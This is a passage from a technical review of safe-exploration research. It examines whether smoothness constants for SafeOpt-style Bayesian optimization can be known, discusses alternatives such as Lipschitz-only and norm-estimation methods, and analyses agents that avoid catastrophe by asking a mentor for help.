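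The risk is limited because the designer must know a bound on how fast the system can move, so a wrong input lasting a few microseconds can't take it far. The designer must also know that there is always an input that would pass the test with some margin. The optimistic choice either works or produces data that rule it out, and the test becomes passable again after a finite number of such trials. So if the system starts well inside the safe region and the controller measures fast enough, the system will stay safe with probability at least 1−δ. (The published condition sets a minimum time between measurements, but the surrounding text and the argument both require a maximum.) Measuring faster would not help in Heaven or Hell, where a single action is final.

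Capone and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, on the cruise control and a quadrotor, with a measurement every 10 microseconds. Both systems stayed safe, and the car's controller stopped needing exploratory inputs after about six seconds and the quadrotor's after about two. In 100 runs at each of several sampling rates, the method sometimes failed at the lower rates, but less often than random exploratory inputs did.

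The experiments depart from the theorem in two ways. The theorem takes the kernel as given, but the program fitted the kernel's settings to ten data points collected beforehand. The number of trials that determines the required sampling rate is also hard to compute, so Capone and colleagues suggest approximating it by sampling states and inputs, or using a possibly crude bound. The race cars in the other experiments ran at 60 commands per second, a rate some 1,700 times lower than in these simulations.

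## Can the smoothness constants be known?

Nearly all the theorems for continuous systems assume that the designer can supply B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Even Capone and colleagues, whose dynamics model can start from zero, assume such a number for every coordinate of the state. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that nobody can supply it. (Bayesian optimization is a search for the best setting of a system in as few trials as possible, guided by a Gaussian process. SafeOpt is its best-known safe version.)

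Their argument runs as follows.

1. SafeOpt's safety depends on its confidence intervals, and the formula for their width factor β is valid only if the true norm is at most B.
2. Nobody can derive a number for B from what engineers ordinarily know about a system.
3. SafeOpt is meant for systems where a single violation is too costly. The designer therefore has to fix B before the first trial and can't find it by trial and error.
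4. So the guarantee does not carry over to real systems.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They write that nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about engineering knowledge. To support it, the 2024 paper reviews the known formulas for the norm. Some define the norm as a limit over more and more points of the function, so any finite number of points gives only a lower bound. Others sum the function's frequency components, giving higher frequencies more weight. These formulas explain what the norm means, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case where anyone has used them to get an upper bound. Most other kernel methods only need the norm to be finite,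 which may be why the problem got little attention.

### What the norm measures

For the kernel e^(−|x−x′|) and functions on the interval from −1 to 1, the norm has a simple formula:

‖f‖² = ½[f(−1)² + f(1)²] + ½∫(f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx.

The function f(x) = sin(2πx) is 0 at both ends of the interval, the integral of f² is 1, and the integral of f′² is 4π², or about 39.5. So ‖f‖² is about 20.2 and the norm is 4.50. The Lipschitz constant of f is its steepest slope, 2π, or about 6.28, whereas the norm depends on how steep f is over the whole interval.

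Smoother kernels also count how fast the slope changes, and how fast that changes in turn. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the norms of several functions under three kernels from one family:

| Function | Steepest slope | Norm, roughest kernel | Norm, smoother kernel | Norm, smoothest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V shape, 0 in the middle and 1 at both ends | 1 | 1.53 | infinite | infinite |
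| x² | 2 | 1.59 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| e^(−x/2) | 0.82 | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| sin(2πx) | 6.28 | 4.50 | 21.2 | 64.7 |

An engineer can interpret the slope column. For the walking robot, the slope limits how much steadiness the robot can lose with each extra centimetre of step length. The norm is much harder to judge, because it depends on the kernel as well as the function. The same sine wave has a norm of 4.5 under one kernel and 65 under another. The V shape has a gentle slope, but its kink gives it an infinite norm under two of the kernels. Under the roughest kernel, e^(−x/2) has a larger norm than x², although its steepest slope is less than half as large.

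The claim that no one can derive B has exceptions. With the roughest kernel, if f stays between −M and M and its slope never exceeds L, the formula gives ‖f‖² ≤ 2M² + L². For the sine wave this bound is 6.4, not far above the true value of 4.5. Fiedler and colleagues limit their claim to "non-trivial cases", and this case is very simple. The smoother kernels also need limits on second and third derivatives, and the kernel in the step-length example involves derivatives of every order. A designer who knows L can use it for safety directly, without B.

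### Too small or too large

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and gave each a safety threshold that made part of its range unsafe. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01 where the algorithm uses it. The last column below gives the score of the best setting found, on a scale from the threshold (0%) to the true maximum (100%).

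| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (the true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

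With B at a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was still below the 1% that δ allows. But the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst one the rate was over 13 times that limit. With B at twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs never started, and even with B equal to the true norm, 30% didn't. Choosing a generous B can therefore keep many runs from starting, and as Fiedler and colleagues point out, a user who can't judge the norm also can't tell which value would be generous.

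Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. When the guessed norm was five times the true norm, no setting passed the safety test, so the algorithm could not try any.

These functions are synthetic, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a real robot would fail, but they are good evidence that the failures don't require unusual conditions.

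### The hand-picked constant

Most users of SafeOpt have avoided B. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that computed β from the theory. The experiments with SafeMDP and an early application to quadrotors used β = 2, and later work on robots used 3 or 4. One likely reason is that the original formula for β has large constants and its successor contains the information gain, which is hard to compute.

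The choice of 2 has some logic, because if the function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, an interval of two standard deviations would contain its value at any one point with probability 95%. But SafeOpt requires its intervals to be right at all points and all times, for a function that is fixed and may not resemble a typical draw.

Fiedler and colleagues also tested the intervals separately from SafeOpt. They drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each of 100 functions. On average, the intervals with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets. This test was harsh, since by their description all the data came from one quarter of the domain they checked. The violations in the table are more informative, because there SafeOpt chose its own trials.

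Their first remedy is to compute β from the data with a newer formula, as in the three SafeOpt rows with a stated B. This removes the arbitrary constant but still requires B.

Fiedler and colleagues accept that robots using hand-picked constants have worked, and infer that such algorithms are cautious in practice but do not satisfy a hard safety constraint. If a user found the constant by trial and error, any failures during that search also count as part of the learning.

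### Relying on a slope limit instead

LoSBO, which stands for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is Fiedler and colleagues' own solution. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a score y at x, the algorithm adds x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L·|x − x′| on the way to x′. If E is 0.1, a measurement 0.7 above the threshold therefore certifies the same step lengths as a SafeOpt lower bound 0.6 above it.

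If L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, and this guarantee has no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or a small β can slow the search but can't cause a violation. But LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best safely reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are functions on which it explores badly, though they didn't encounter any.

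In the tests, LoSBO had no violations in a million runs and performed better than SafeOpt with the true norm. The lack of violations was certain in advance, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, added 10%, and set E to twice the real noise limit. The tests show that LoSBO explores well when L is right, but they did not test whether a designer could get L right.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and E are usually unknown too. Fiedler and colleagues answer that control engineers have long used both, and that L can come from physics or a detailed simulation, but they agree that nobody can estimate L by experiment here, because the experiments would already have to be safe.

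L can also be enormous. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues mention a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. If the score is this final distance, L must be at least 100 million, and LoSBO would take only tiny steps in a. Small steps are probably right so close to instability, but a single such place sets L for the whole range.

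### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it from data. The norm of the smoothest function through the data can be computed, but it is never larger than the true function's norm. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable bound that isn't overly cautious an open problem. It suggests multiplying the fitted norm by a safety factor, but gives no rule for how large the factor must be.

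PACSBO, the 2024 algorithm, gets its safety margin from random functions.

1. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, makes a first guess at B.
2. The algorithm generates thousands of random functions that pass through the measured points, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere. It computes the norm of each.
3. It accepts the guess if it is at least the average of these norms plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Otherwise it generates more functions, and eventually raises the guess.

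A known B can be replaced by the assumption that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions. For a function with a norm of 1, the accepted B had to be at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the random functions are too smooth.

In a test with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt explored slowly with B = 10 and made unsafe trials with B = 0.4. PACSBO stayed safe even when its random functions were far too smooth. Its guarantee meant little in that case, so the neural network's guess must have kept it safe. PACSBO also made 15 trials without a failure on a real pendulum that a motor balances by swinging an arm. The theorem covers only the estimate of B, and the paper leaves a proof of safety to later work.

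The 2025 algorithm, which has a safety theorem, uses the largest norm left among 1,000 random functions after discarding fewer than 80 of the highest, rather than the average. The theorem assumes that the true norm and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function, since nobody knows the true distribution. With their settings, the theorem allows an unsafe trial in about 11% of runs (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), and there is a further 1% chance that the random functions are unrepresentative.

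There also seems to be a gap in the proof. The algorithm makes a new estimate after every trial and, in the proof, keeps the smallest so far. Each estimate may be too low with probability 10%, and the proof assigns the same 10% to the smallest one. But the smallest of many is more likely to be too low than any single one. If 20 estimates erred independently, the smallest would be too low 88% of the time. In fact the estimates share most of their data, so the true figure should be much lower, but I can't see what keeps it at 10%.

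In tests, the estimate fell below the true norm for only 2 of 200 functions. This is reassuring, but those functions were built in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption was close to true by design. In six simulated control tasks, the algorithm improved a pre-trained controller each time without a violation, whereas SafeOpt with a small B often ran unsafe trials, such as crashing a lunar lander in wind. The algorithm also tuned the real pendulum safely over 30 trials.

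Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by fitting the function through increasingly dense sets of points and extrapolating the rising norm of the fits to its limit. In one dimension, with up to 513 points, nearly all their estimates were within half a per cent of the true value. The variant meant to give an upper bound was too low once (4.49873 against a true value of 4.49880). In a control example with two inputs, they used the estimate to bound the error of an approximation of an existing controller that needs less computation, and found no violation of the bound on a grid of 10,000 points.

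This method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than a finite norm requires. It also needs noise-free measurements spread densely over the whole range. That suits copying a controller on a computer, but a robot measuring step lengths this way would have to take unsafe steps too.

### Allowing some violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop the norm bound and allow up to a share α of trials, chosen by the user, to be unsafe. With α = 0.1 and 50 trials, at most five may be unsafe. Online conformal prediction widens or narrows its intervals according to how often they have been wrong.

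Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a tally that rises after an unsafe trial and falls a little after a safe one, and sets β from the tally. At a tally of 0, β is 0 and the algorithm uses its best estimate with no margin. At 0.95, β is about 2. At 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm stays in the initial safe set until the tally falls below 1. This makes the limit hold for any function, with certainty if the safety measurements are exact. If they are noisy, the limit holds with a chosen probability, and the user must know a bound on how often the noise is large. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic and real-world data support these results.

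This method replaces the smoothness assumption with the assumption that the system survives its violations and somebody can detect them. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a drug company wants to limit how many of the molecules it tests have side effects. The method doesn't help a robot that can't recover from a single fall. Setting α low enough to allow less than one violation in the whole run would again require perfect safety, and an algorithm can guarantee that for an arbitrary function only by never leaving the initial safe set.

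### Why data alone cannot settle it

No method can get an upper bound on the norm from finite data without assuming something more about the function. Suppose one function is 0 everywhere on the interval from −1 to 1, and a second is the same except for a triangular dip to −1, 0.002 wide, between two measured points. Both fit the data perfectly. By the formula for the roughest kernel, the second has a norm of about 32, and making the dip a thousand times narrower would raise the norm to about 1,000. The 0.002 dip fits between even 513 evenly spaced points, which are about 0.004 apart, and any finite number of points leaves room for a narrower dip.

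This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, because the data are the same in both worlds but a setting inside the dip is disastrous in one of them. The Lipschitz constant L is just as hard to determine from the data, since the dip has a slope of 1,000. LoSBO excludes the dip by assuming a smaller L, Tokmak and colleagues by assuming that such functions are rare, and Wenzel and colleagues by assuming extra smoothness and points dense enough to reveal the trend.

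Some assumption is unavoidable, so it matters whether anyone can check it without running the dangerous trial. An engineer who knows the robot's legs can judge whether one more millimetre of step length could turn a steady walk into a fall. Hardly anyone could judge whether the norm is below 32, or whether real functions resemble ones a computer generates at random. For a system that can't survive a single violation, I would choose the Lipschitz constant and check it most carefully in places like the edge of instability, where a small change in a setting has a huge effect.

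## Can asking a mentor replace the initial safe set?

Most of the guarantees so far need somebody to specify a safe region or a safe policy before the agent's first step. The agent could instead ask a mentor for help, such as an experienced walker who takes over from the tightrope robot for one step. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when a mentor is enough to keep an agent safe.

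### Survival as a product

A run lasts T steps. At each step the agent receives an *input*, a list of n numbers describing its situation, such as its position on the rope and the wind speed. It then either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action for that input and takes it.

Each step has a *payoff* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all T payoffs is the probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe. If the mentor takes no risks and the agent takes a 1% risk on each of three steps, the mentor's product is 1 and the agent's is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The regret is the difference between the two products, here about 0.03.

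Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to go to zero as T grows, whatever the payoffs are. This is much stricter than the √K regret in the theorems about constrained MDPs, because a total that keeps growing is no use when it measures the chance of a fatal accident. (The regret goes to zero only in the sense that longer planned runs have less of it. Within a single run, risk adds up. The designer tunes the algorithm to the planned length, and an agent with a longer run ahead asks more questions in total.)

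The agent never observes the payoffs. A walker who reaches the far side knows that no step was fatal, but cannot tell whether one of them had a 1% chance of being fatal. The mentor's answers are the agent's only information, so the agent behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are. A guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

### How far one answer reaches

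To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as good for nearby inputs. Formally, there is a constant L such that for all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here μ_t is the payoff, π^m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Suppose the only input is the wind speed and L is 0.01 per metre per second. If the mentor took a short step at 4 m/s, then the payoff of a short step at 4.5 m/s is at most 0.005 lower than the payoff of whatever the mentor would do at 4.5 m/s.

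This inequality compares two actions in the same situation, unlike an ordinary Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the safety of one action changes between situations. But if the mentor always picks the safest action, the inequality follows from a Lipschitz condition. Suppose the safety of any fixed action changes by at most 0.005 between winds of 4 and 4.5 m/s. At 4 m/s, the action the mentor picks for that wind is at least as safe as the one it picks for 4.5 m/s. Moving to 4.5 m/s changes the safety of each action by at most 0.005, so the copied action is at most 0.01 less safe than the one the mentor would pick there.

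Local generalization carries over only the mentor's choice and gives the agent no information about any other action. An analogy, with its map α and distance bound Δ, can also show that an untried step is dangerous. A kernel links all pairs of points too, but turning it into a safe interval requires the norm bound B.

An agent that can ask a mentor needs much less. It has to compute the distance from the current input to earlier inputs on which it asked, but it doesn't need to know L. The designer needs L to judge how strong the guarantee is, because the regret bound is proportional to L. If L is a hundred times larger than the designer thinks, the agent behaves the same way, but the regret bound is a hundred times weaker.

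### Asking rarely can fail completely

Local generalization and a mentor are not enough on their own to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

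The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and two actions.

1. Divide the range into f equal sections, and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is right there.
2. Give the right action a payoff of 1 throughout the section.
3. Give the wrong action a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, falling with slope L to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

Local generalization holds because the wrong action does little harm near an edge, and the mentor's action can change only at an edge. But the coin tosses are independent, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other, and the agent faces a small Heaven or Hell problem in each section where it doesn't ask.

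Suppose L = 1, T is a million and the agent asks 1,000 times. In the proof, f is about the square root of 1,000 × 1,000,000, or 31,600. At least 97% of the sections contain no question, and in those the agent picks the wrong action about half the time. Each wrong action lowers the agent's chance of survival by a fraction 1/(4f) on average, or about 0.000008. About 484,000 mistakes reduce that chance to about e^(−3.8), or 2%.

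The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With 1,000 sections or fewer, the agent could ask once in each. With a million sections, each mistake would reduce the chance of survival so little that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least e^(−1/2), about 61%.

### Mentors with simple habits

The mentor in this proof may switch actions thousands of times along the range. A real mentor probably follows a simpler rule, such as taking short steps whenever the wind is above a certain speed. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple in one of two senses.

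The *VC dimension* of a class with two actions is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign every possible combination of actions. For the wind rule it is 1, because a suitable cut-off can give any one wind speed a short step or a long one, but no cut-off gives a short step at 3 m/s and a long one at 5 m/s. In the proof above, the class has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as the runs get longer.

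The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of wrong guesses that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the opponent picks the inputs one at a time and the learner sees the right action after each guess. It can be infinite even for simple classes. With the wind rule, for example, the opponent can keep choosing a speed halfway between the highest one known to need a long step and the lowest one known to need a short step. Whatever the learner guesses, some cut-off between those two speeds makes it wrong.

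Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can drive both its regret and its rate of asking to zero in either of two cases:

- the class has a finite Littlestone dimension;
- the class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are *σ-smooth*, meaning that no group of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as probable as under a fixed reference distribution.

Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, relies on the same conditions. So with a mentor and local generalization, avoiding catastrophe does not require a simpler class of policies than ordinary online learning does.

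Without local generalization, a limited number of questions to a mentor can't reliably keep the agent safe, even when the mentor's policy comes from a very simple class. Suppose the input space is divided into 31,600 sections, the mentor takes the same action in all but one hidden section, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The class of such policies has VC dimension 2. After 1,000 questions, there is at most about a 3% chance that the agent has asked in the hidden section, yet about 32 of every million inputs will fall there.

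### Follow a default learner, but ask when the input is unfamiliar

In a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a more general version of the algorithm. At each step:

1. A default learner predicts the mentor's action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through its record of past answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
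3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor does and adds the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. With a small fixed probability it also asks, so that the default learner gets examples to learn from.

The second step matters because the mentor's answer in a nearby state doesn't help if it differs from the predicted action. For example, if the learner predicts a long step, the agent needs a similar state in which the mentor took a long step. By local generalization, the loss from a wrong prediction that passes this test is at most Lε.

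The algorithm needs both halves. With T = 1 million, L = 1 and a one-dimensional state between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give ε = 0.001. An agent that only copied the nearest answer could make a mistake of size 0.001 on every step, for a total of 1,000. An agent that only followed the default learner would make about 32 mistakes, any of which could be fatal. Together, the two halves limit the damage to about 32 mistakes of at most 0.001 each, for a total of 0.032.

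### From guessing to irreversible worlds

The follow-up paper proves this result, and one about reward, using three *reductions*. Each shows that an algorithm that does well on one problem can be turned into an algorithm that does well on a harder one.

The argument starts with a learner that sees the right answer after every guess. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension d and contains a policy that is always right, as the mentor's is here, some such learner makes at most d mistakes, however long it runs.

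In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor at an average of only k randomly chosen steps and trains the learner only on those, which multiplies the limit on mistakes by T/k. In the example, k is about 31,600, so a learner with d = 1 makes at most about 32 mistakes on average.

The second reduction adds the distance test and multiplies the limit on the number of mistakes by Lε to get a limit on the risk. The test requires extra questions, roughly as many as the balls of radius ε needed to cover the states the agent visits. In one dimension that is on the order of 1,000.

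The third reduction concerns an MDP in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The agent now aims to earn reward as well as survive. Regret compares the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same start. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that picks Hell while its mentor picks Heaven has a regret of T − 1, whereas the PAC-MDP definition counts only one mistake.

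The algorithm does not change. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts by asking how much reward the mentor's actions would earn in the *agent's* states. The first part is the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would take in the same states, and the second is the loss from having reached worse states. To bound the second part, they apply the catastrophe guarantee to payoffs that represent transition probabilities, which they can do because the guarantee holds for all admissible payoffs at once. If the total risk is at most R, the agent's chance of being in any given group of states differs from the mentor's by no more than about R at any step. The reward per step is at most 1, so the total regret is at most (T + 1)R.

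With R = 0.032, the agent loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million points. In general, the regret and the number of questions over T steps both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space, so the per-step average of each goes to zero. The paper presents this as the first known guarantee of its kind for MDPs with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states. The guarantee assumes a mentor, a learnable class, and local generalization for the transition probabilities.

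The version that uses VC dimension also requires σ-smooth transitions. No fixed σ works for a robot that has infinitely many possible positions and moves deterministically. A guarantee for such a robot has to rely on a finite Littlestone dimension, and even the wind rule doesn't have one if the wind speed can take any value.

### A million steps

The limits on the risk and on the share of steps with a question both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps give:

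| Dimension of the state space | Threshold ε | Mistakes by the default learner | Regret (added risk of catastrophe) | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.53 | 53% |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks on more than half of its steps and may still be 53 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe. Reducing that gap to 10 percentage points would take a run of 10²² steps, because the number of small balls needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension (the *curse of dimensionality*). The missing factors make the VC case worse. In one dimension, the logarithm alone multiplies the regret by about 10.

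The first paper's algorithm strikes a different balance. In one dimension it has a regret of about 0.01 but asks on 10% of steps.

That paper also gives a result with no hidden constants, for one-dimensional inputs and a mentor whose policy switches only a few times. The agent divides the range into small buckets, asks the mentor once in each, and repeats that answer for later inputs in the same bucket. When a bucket has been used for a set number of steps, the agent splits it in half and asks again. Only buckets that contain one of the mentor's switches can cause mistakes, and the splitting keeps shrinking them. With L = 1, a million inputs between 0 and 1, a single switch and buckets 0.0001 wide, the agent asks on at most 5% of steps and has a regret of at most 0.04. The method works for the wind rule even if an opponent picks the inputs, although ordinary online learning fails in that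 setting.

### Earlier agents with mentors

Earlier results about mentors used different assumptions. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the MDP and the mentor's habits. The mentor must never enter a trap, and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-run action in every state. The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and, for a while, follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it lets the mentor act for that step.

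Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor is a cautious walker who takes the best step only 5% of the time, the agent will eventually take it nearly always, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do almost as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent also asks the mentor far fewer questions. With a discount factor of 0.999999, which makes rewards a million steps away matter, the formulas give a regret of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 32 questions, before the factors that depend on the hypotheses. Those factors include N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so with only ten hypotheses the bound on regret rises to about 1, the top of the scale, and guarantees nothing.

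*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent request a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when that policy runs, so somebody must be able to try the policy harmlessly, perhaps in a simulator. In a large class of MDPs with traps, the regret grows as √T and the number of transitions requested grows only as the logarithm of T. Plaut and colleagues point out that both can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In experiments on some illustrative grid worlds, the method did better than standard algorithms such as R-Max.

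Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the weakest assumptions about the world. Their agent assigns a probability to each world in a countable list, which must include the true world. It takes the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches β, say 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across them. It asks the mentor when that value is zero, and sometimes when the mentor might do much better.

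Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, provided a computer could recognize it within certain limits on time and memory. Suppose the event is a bolt falling into the street. Consider a twin of the true world that is identical until a bolt falls, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then, the data fit both worlds equally well, so the twin always has the same fraction c of the true world's probability. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers, and any action that would drop a bolt is worth 0 in the worst case. The agent then does something else or asks. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

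1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the probability it first gave to the true world. This argument is the reverse of the one Cohen and colleagues used to show that some agents must try everything, where the imagined twin led to maximal reward.

The theorem deals with a danger that ASE can't handle, because nobody has to list the event or even notice it. But the agent has to be extremely cautious. With w = 1/1,000 and c = 1/100, a 95% guarantee needs β to be within 5 in 10 million of 1. A more complicated world would start with a much smaller w, although a period of watching the mentor could raise it. The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event, even by accident, because it then has a precedent. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor could from the agent's current situation, and its chance of asking goes to zero, but the theorems give no rate for either.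 Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple lists of worlds.

Plaut and colleagues avoid reasoning about whole worlds for this reason, but their algorithm isn't practical yet either. It compares a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the whole policy class. In the first paper, with one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and a VC dimension of 10, the formula allows up to about 10⁵⁶ candidates.

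### Is the mentor safe, and quick enough?

All of these results depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fall at each step, the agent can have zero regret over a million steps and still have a 63% chance of falling at least once. Plaut and colleagues reply that if a high-stakes application has no nearly safe mentor, it may be better not to pursue it.

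The mentor also has to be competent in the states that the *agent* reaches. For example, a person who walks well may never have wobbled the way a robot does. But demonstrating an action requires less of a mentor than supervising does. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor who watches and intervenes may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves.

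A human mentor also could not answer questions fast enough. A robot that takes two steps a second completes a million steps in just under six days. It would ask a question every 16 seconds on average in the one-dimensional example, and more than one a second in ten dimensions.

But only the questions about unfamiliar states must be answered before the robot moves. Those at randomly chosen steps only train the default learner, and in the follow-up's algorithm the agent takes its predicted action whatever the answer is. The mentor could answer them after the step, although the proof requires the answer before the next one. In one dimension there are on the order of 1,000 questions about unfamiliar states, or about one every eight minutes. In ten dimensions there are about 285,000, or one every two seconds, and a robot that is losing its balance can't wait two seconds for an answer.

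### Recognizing the unfamiliar

The algorithm is safe only if the agent can tell when a state is unfamiliar. To do this, the agent needs exact distances between states, based on a description of the state for which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They argue that such detection is still easier than constructing the description. For example, if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm for a spot on an X-ray, then 3 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but should count as far apart.

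Suppose a robot's description of its state includes its position and speed but not the wind. It learned in a sports hall and now stands on a rope outdoors. The distance from its current state to the nearest one where the mentor answered may be zero, so it doesn't ask, and it takes a step that was safe only indoors. Local generalization is false here because two identical inputs need different actions. The same wind made ASE fail when the designer declared Δ = 0, and having a mentor doesn't solve the problem.

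Putting everything that might matter into the description would fix this, but each added variable raises the dimension and therefore the number of questions. The designer has to decide in advance which features of the world can be fatal, and that takes much of the knowledge that asking a mentor was supposed to make unnecessary.

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded demonstrations at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. That would bring back something like the initial safe set, although a mentor who records demonstrations doesn't have to list every possible outcome or prove that the set is closed. Their agent also learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can't learn from a harmless fall onto the mat. They would like future agents to learn from mishaps that are bad but not catastrophic, as ASE's robot does on the practice rope.
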